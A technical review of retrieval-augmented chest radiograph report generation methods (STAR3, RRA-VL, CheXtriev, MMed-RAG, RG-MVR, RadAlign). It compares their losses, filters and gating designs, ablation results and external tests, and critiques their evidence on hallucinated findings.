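*Spatio-Temporal and Clinical Conditioning for Fine-Grained Radiology Report Retrieval* (Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi, 2026) describes STAR3, a system that builds reports entirely from retrieved sentences. STAR3 locates 29 anatomical regions. For each one, it combines the current image with the same region in the previous scan and with the doctor's stated reason for the examination. It then predicts whether the region needs a sentence and whether it is normal. Sentences for normal regions come from a pool of normal descriptions, and those for abnormal regions come from a separate pool. Rules then remove duplicates and contradictions.

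Training includes sentences about the same region with one finding reversed, such as "effusion" in place of "no effusion". If $s^+$ is the region's similarity to the correct sentence and $s^-$ its similarity to the reversed one, the loss is

$$\max\left(0,\ \gamma - (s^+ - s^-)\right)$$

The margin γ sets how much higher the correct sentence's similarity should be than the incorrect one's. With a margin of 0.2 and similarities of 0.70 for the correct sentence and 0.65 for the incorrect one, the loss is 0.15. It falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.2. Kim and Lee found dual encoders that barely respond to "no", and this loss targets that weakness.

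STAR3 scored 0.713 on findings extracted by CheXbert, compared with 0.685 for AHIVE, an earlier retrieval system. Sloan and colleagues also report a much lower score on RadCliQ, an estimate of report errors, with 0.569 compared with 3.781 for an earlier system. But the older figure is probably on a different scale, because BioViL-T scored 0.645 when they rescored it with their own software. Their ablations compare detectors and ways of combining the image with the clinical text, but none removes the regional search or the previous scan, so it is unknown how much either contributes.

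Sloan and colleagues argue that using only human-written sentences reduces hallucination. This prevents the model from inventing sentences, but a sentence written about one patient can still be false for another. One of their rules may also add errors. When several retrieved sentences describe the same finding, the system prioritizes those with words like "stable" or "unchanged". Such wording would be wrong for a patient without an earlier scan, and the rule as described makes no exception for these patients.

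### Letting the doctor choose the region

*Anatomy-Aware Conditional Image-Text Retrieval* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RRA-VL, a model whose query is a scan and the name of a region, such as "right lung base". The model applies attention from the region name to the image patches and combines the result with the name itself. It then searches for past patients with the same disease in the same region.

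To obtain training examples, they used GPT-4o to extract regions and diseases from reports. Each example has a query with vector *a*, a matching case *p*, and a case *n* with a different disease. The loss is

$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert a-p\rVert - \lVert a-n\rVert + \alpha\right)$$

It pulls the matching case closer and pushes the other away until their distances differ by at least α. The table shows how often the first result had the correct disease.

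| Model | Same disease, same region | Same disease, any region |
|---|---|---|
| BioViL | 11.6% | 24.0% |
| RRA-VL without this loss | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| RRA-VL with this loss | 65.1% | 68.0% |

These scores may overstate how much the model uses the image. Every query concerned a region known to be diseased, and the model can infer a lot about the disease from the region's name alone. If the heart is abnormal, for example, cardiomegaly is a good guess. Searching with the region's name but no scan would measure this effect.

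The training could also make the model worse at telling left from right. Zheng and colleagues randomly flipped the radiographs horizontally, which moves the right lung to the other side of the image. They do not mention swapping "left" and "right" in the text to match.

They also compared regional search with whole-scan search. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short diagnosis from the top retrieved report, then rated from 1 to 5 how well it agreed with the patient's own report for that region. The average rating was 3.22 with regional search and 2.40 with whole-scan search. This is some of the best evidence for regional search, but it again covers only diseased regions, and a language model both wrote and rated the diagnoses.

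### Comparing scans region by region

*CheXtriev* retrieves similar scans without generating reports, so it isolates the effect of regions on the search. It computes a vector for each of 18 regions and combines the vectors with a graph transformer, a network in which every region can use information from the others. The hit ratio is the share of the top five retrieved scans that have the same finding as the query, averaged over nine findings.

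| Method | Hit ratio | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image features | 36.1% | 49.0% |
| Average of the region features | 39.7% | 51.8% |
| Full CheXtriev | 40.7% | 55.1% |

Averaging the region features produced most of the improvement in the hit ratio. The graph transformer mainly improved the ranking, which average precision also measures.

Small findings were still hard to retrieve. For pneumothorax, the hit ratio rose from 8.5% with whole-image features to 12.5%, so about seven out of eight retrieved scans did not show a pneumothorax. If a generator were given the reports for the retrieved scans, most would contain nothing useful about the pneumothorax and could lead it to include findings that are absent from the patient's scan.

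All the query scans in this test had at least one finding, so neither RRA-VL nor CheXtriev was tested on normal scans. AR-RRG was, but its generator was fine-tuned only on abnormal ones.

### Cutting the list where similarity drops

A system can also filter the results before they reach the generator. In *MMed-RAG*, Xia and colleagues look for a sharp drop in similarity. If $S_i$ is the similarity of the *i*-th result, they calculate

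$$u_i = \log\frac{S_i}{S_{i+1}}$$

and discard everything after the first point at which $u_i$ exceeds a threshold. Similarities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.60 give values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.37. With a threshold of 0.1, the system keeps the first three reports. If all the similarities were half as large, the ratios would be the same and the system would still keep three, even though they match the scan less well.

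The ablation covers chest radiographs from IU X-ray and retinal photographs. The question-answering scores are averages of accuracy, F1 and AUC, and the report scores are averages of three measures of wording.

| Version | Chest, questions | Chest, reports | Retina, questions | Retina, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 69.0 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 13.4 |
| + retrieval | 77.1 | 13.2 | 72.7 | 15.9 |
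| + similarity cut | 79.6 | 17.9 | 75.7 | 17.2 |
| + preference training | 85.8 | 29.8 | 87.2 | 20.4 |

The cut raised the question scores by two to three points, either because it removed poor matches or because it shortened the list. Removing the same number of reports at random would separate the two explanations. The scores also do not show whether the cut reduced false findings.

### Filtering by findings instead of similarity

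Idoko and colleagues compared similarity with another criterion, agreement between the findings in the retrieved report and those in the patient's own report. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of findings, their agreement is

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In the example above, the new scan shows only an effusion, while patient F's report lists an effusion and cardiomegaly. One of the two findings appears in both, so *J* is 0.5.

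One simulation applied several filters to the three reports retrieved for each of 100 studies. A finding is unsupported if it appears in the reports that remain after filtering but not in the patient's own report. Coverage is the share of the patient's findings that the remaining reports mention.

| Filter | Reports kept | Unsupported findings | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 0.60 |
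| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| *J* at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| *J* at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| No unsupported findings allowed | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Requiring a *J* of at least 0.2 removed 61% of the unsupported findings without reducing coverage. Idoko and colleagues conclude that useful and harmful retrieved content can be separated. However, the unchanged coverage follows almost automatically from the definition of *J*. A report that shares no findings with the patient's own has a *J* of 0, and removing it cannot reduce coverage. A report that shares one finding falls below 0.2 only if the two reports list at least six different findings between them.

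The same is true of normal scans. The filter removed every abnormal report for all 28 normal patients, but any abnormal report has a *J* of 0 when the patient's own report contains no findings.

Comparing the most similar report with the filter at a threshold of 0.4 is more informative, since both keep about one report per study. Label agreement left about a third as many unsupported findings and gave higher coverage. But it used labels from the patient's own report, which doesn't exist before the system writes it, so the result shows what a perfect classifier could achieve.

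When Idoko and colleagues replaced the true labels with findings from LLaVA-1.5's image-only report, coverage fell to 0.16 because that report missed too many findings. They recommend using a dedicated chest X-ray classifier instead. The simulation also counts findings in the retrieved reports, not in generated ones, so a 61% reduction in unsupported input does not necessarily mean 61% fewer hallucinations.

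Choosing reports partly by a classifier's predicted labels helped in the chest CT experiments by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues. But such a filter can also reinforce the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly predicts cardiomegaly, the filter favours reports that mention it, and the generator then receives the same error from two sources.

### Why the results on similarity differ

Idoko and colleagues found no evidence that patients with a more similar closest case had fewer false findings. Xia and colleagues instead compare the similarity of results within one patient's list. A sudden drop within a list could be informative even if the overall level of similarity is not.

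The length of the list matters too. In the example that Xia and colleagues plot, the drop comes after about nine results, whereas Idoko and colleagues retrieved only three. MMed-RAG also trains a separate retriever for each type of medical image, while Idoko and colleagues used BiomedCLIP without further training. In Idoko and colleagues' results, similarities to the closest case varied so little that even a fall from the highest to the lowest would give a $u_i$ of only 0.13, which would leave little basis for cutting the list by similarity.

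The outcomes are different as well. A filter that improves the average answer may still let false findings through.

### Building agreement into the search

According to *AR-RRG*, FactMM-RAG uses RadGraph to find pairs of reports with consistent facts, then trains its retriever on these pairs. It therefore needs no labels from the new patient's report. When Xia and colleagues tested it with LLaVA-Med, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 84.5% on IU X-ray questions, but only from 75.8% to 77.6% on MIMIC-CXR.

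*RadAlign* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) first matches the scan to diagnostic criteria, such as the visible signs of a disease, and uses these matches to predict the disease. It then retrieves past reports with similar criteria and gives them to a language model along with the prediction. RadAlign scored 0.678 on GREEN, a measure of clinical errors in reports where higher is better, compared with 0.634 for the best earlier system.

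The language model in RadAlign receives only text. Gu and colleagues tried adding the visual features but found that the model could not interpret them without further training. One reviewer warned that a generator given only the disease, general criteria and past reports would probably hallucinate symptoms. For example, the prediction "pleural effusion" does not specify a side, so the model might copy the side from another patient's report. Two reviewers noted that the submitted experiments did not isolate the contribution of retrieval.

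### Weighing the reports against the scan

Filtering either keeps a report or removes it. RG-MVR, the system of Fan and colleagues, instead adjusts how strongly the retrieved text influences the result. It combines the embeddings of the most relevant reports into one vector *r* and compares it with the image vector *v*:

$$g = \sigma(W[v; r]), \qquad e = g\odot r + (1-g)\odot v$$

Here $[v; r]$ joins the two vectors end to end, *W* is a matrix of learned weights, and σ converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The gate *g* therefore sets how much of each coordinate comes from the reports and how much from the image.

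Suppose one coordinate is 0.8 in the reports and 0.1 in the image. A gate of 0.9 gives 0.73, close to the reports' value, while a gate of 0.2 gives 0.24, close to the image's. The formula doesn't make the gate small when the two disagree, so the model has to learn this during training.

The gate also does not control all the retrieved information, because a second vector, which summarises the retrieved reports, bypasses it. The next module weights the image, this summary and the gated vector. The model then predicts whether each finding should be reported as present, absent or uncertain, or not mentioned, and passes these predictions to the text decoder.

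| Version | Clinical F1 | Hallucination rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.460 | 41.5% | 8.6% |
| Retrieval with gate | 0.477 | 46.0% | 10.8% |
| Adaptive weights only | 0.482 | 44.7% | 10.5% |
| Finding predictions only | 0.467 | 43.9% | 10.3% |
| All three | 0.483 | 39.1% | 8.1% |
| All three, fixed loss weights | 0.467 | 48.1% | 10.7% |

Each part raised the hallucination rate when added alone, but all three together reduced it slightly. The last row shows that this improvement depends on how training balances two objectives, reproducing the report's wording and predicting the findings. The complete system had more hallucinations than the base model when the balance was fixed, and the rate was nine points lower when the balance was learned. Fan and colleagues did not remove the gate by itself, so its effect is unknown.

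Idoko and colleagues designed a gate whose inputs include the similarity between the scan and each report. They did not build it, because their results suggested that this similarity would not identify harmful reports.

### Training with the wrong image

*MMed-RAG* also trains the generator to depend more on the scan. Xia and colleagues use direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour one response over another. They build three kinds of training pair:

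- **Image dependence:** The model answers correctly with the retrieved text, both with the real image and with a noisy image of another patient. Training favours the answer with the real image over the same answer with the noisy one.
- **Useful text:** The model is wrong without retrieval but right with it. Training favours the answer it gave with the text.
- **Misleading text:** The model is right without retrieval but wrong with it. Training favours the answer it gave without the text.

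To create the noisy image, they select the least similar image in the dataset and add random noise. If *x* is the input with the real image and $x^*$ the input with the noisy one, the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_o(y_w\mid x)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x^*)}{\pi_o(y_l\mid x^*)}\right)$$

The model being trained assigns the probabilities $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy made before training assigns $\pi_o$. The constant α sets how strongly changes in probability affect the loss.

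In an image-dependence pair, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the same answer. Suppose the retrieved text mentions an effusion, and the original model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.8 for both the real image and the noisy one. The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. With α = 1, it falls to 0.44 if training raises the probability to 0.9 for the real image and lowers it to 0.5 for the noisy one. If the probability stays at 0.8 for the real image and still drops to 0.5 for the noisy one, the loss falls to 0.49.

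Most of the reduction in this example therefore comes from the model answering less confidently when the image is noisy. It could do this just by recognising noise, without learning to check whether a clear scan shows an effusion. In practice, misleading reports usually accompany clear scans. A harder training pair would use a clear scan of a patient without an effusion, as in the opposite-label swaps of Lotfinia and colleagues.

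Xia and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training increases the weight of the image. They define the weight as the average squared change in the log-probability of an answer as the image changes:

$$\mathrm{wt}(x_v,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_v}\log\pi(y\mid x)\right)^2\right]$$

where $x_v$ is the image. A high weight means that the output responds to the image, but not that it responds to the right part or in the right direction. A model that depends on a marker at the edge of a radiograph could also have a high weight.

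### What preference training improved

Preference training produced the largest gains in the *MMed-RAG* ablation. In the noisy-image test on retina questions, the share of wrong answers that the retrieved text corrected fell from 55.1% to 28.2%. With the original images, the share of errors on questions that the model had answered correctly without retrieval fell from 43.3% to 8.4%. The second result is more convincing because the first test uses the same kind of noisy images as the training.

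Each kind of pair also improved results on its own. On the chest X-ray questions, the average score rose from 69.0 to 80.2 with image-dependence pairs, 80.3 with useful-text pairs and 81.3 with misleading-text pairs. These similar gains suggest that much of the benefit comes from something the pairs share, such as extra training on correct answers. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on those answers would help test this.

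*MMed-RAG* had only a small advantage over *RULE*, the group's earlier method, on questions about MIMIC-CXR. Its AUC was higher, but its accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 83.9% for *RULE*, which uses preference training only to reduce over-reliance on retrieved text. For generated reports, *MMed-RAG* raised BLEU from 18.6 to 23.3 but lowered ROUGE-L from 16.0 to 12.3. Both scores measure wording, so they don't show whether the reports contained fewer false findings. VALOR, which uses no retrieval, trains the generator more directly by rewarding reports that match the scan.

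### Results at other hospitals

Fan and colleagues trained RG-MVR on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 4,168 records from IU X-ray. On most measures, the model's wording matched the reference reports better than that of earlier systems, but its clinical F1 fell from 0.483 to 0.202. REVTAF, which also aligns retrieved text with the image and fuses the two, reached 0.273.

The drop was larger on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. The last row shows the results when the system received the correct findings from the reference reports.

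| Version | Clinical F1 | Reports with a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.099 | 20 of 22 |
| RG-MVR | 0.071 | 9 of 22 |
| RG-MVR without retrieval | 0.049 | 15 of 22 |
| RG-MVR with the correct findings | 0.462 | 5 of 22 |

Retrieval does not seem to have caused the drop, since F1 was no higher without it. The 95% confidence intervals of the first three versions all start at zero and overlap widely, so their order could be due to chance. Removing retrieval also left the overall false-positive rate unchanged at 7.4%, although the errors were spread over more reports.

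Supplying the correct findings raised CheXbert F1 sharply, which suggests that the system had trouble recognising disease in these images. Some of this gain is automatic, because the system received the same kind of labels that CheXbert used to score it. RadGraph F1 barely changed, falling from 0.082 to 0.080.

Two physicians also reviewed the reports. They found unsupported comparisons with earlier scans in 9 of the 22 RG-MVR reports, compared with 20 from the base model, and unsupported statements about devices or procedures in 7, compared with 15. But 20 of the RG-MVR reports contained at least one incorrect or unsupported statement. The review was not a formal blinded study, and Fan and colleagues could not confirm exactly which files the physicians had seen.

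Other tests on outside datasets are less informative about generated findings. *AR-RRG* reports a BLEU-4 of 0.201 on IU X-ray without training on that dataset, but it gives only wording scores. RadAlign reached an AUC of 0.923 on the same dataset, compared with 0.836 for the best earlier model, but that score measures its disease classifier.

Zheng and colleagues tested RRA-VL on 200 CheXpert images for each of five diseases, this time without naming a region. The first retrieved report had the correct disease for 20.4% of the images, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

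### Tests with wrong reports

The best way to test these safeguards is to supply reports that contradict the scan. Idoko and colleagues did this, but with a generator that had no safeguard. The noisy-image test in *MMed-RAG* is the closest equivalent for a system with one. But it creates the mismatch by changing the image, and an unreadable image cannot show that a retrieved finding is absent.

The published experiments on *AR-RRG*, STAR3 and RG-MVR use only the reports or sentences that each system's own search returned, so they do not show what happens when that search fails badly. With regional retrieval, researchers could test this precisely by replacing "Heart size normal" with "Moderate cardiomegaly" in the retrieved text, leaving the scan and all other sentences unchanged, and counting how often the generator reports an enlarged heart.
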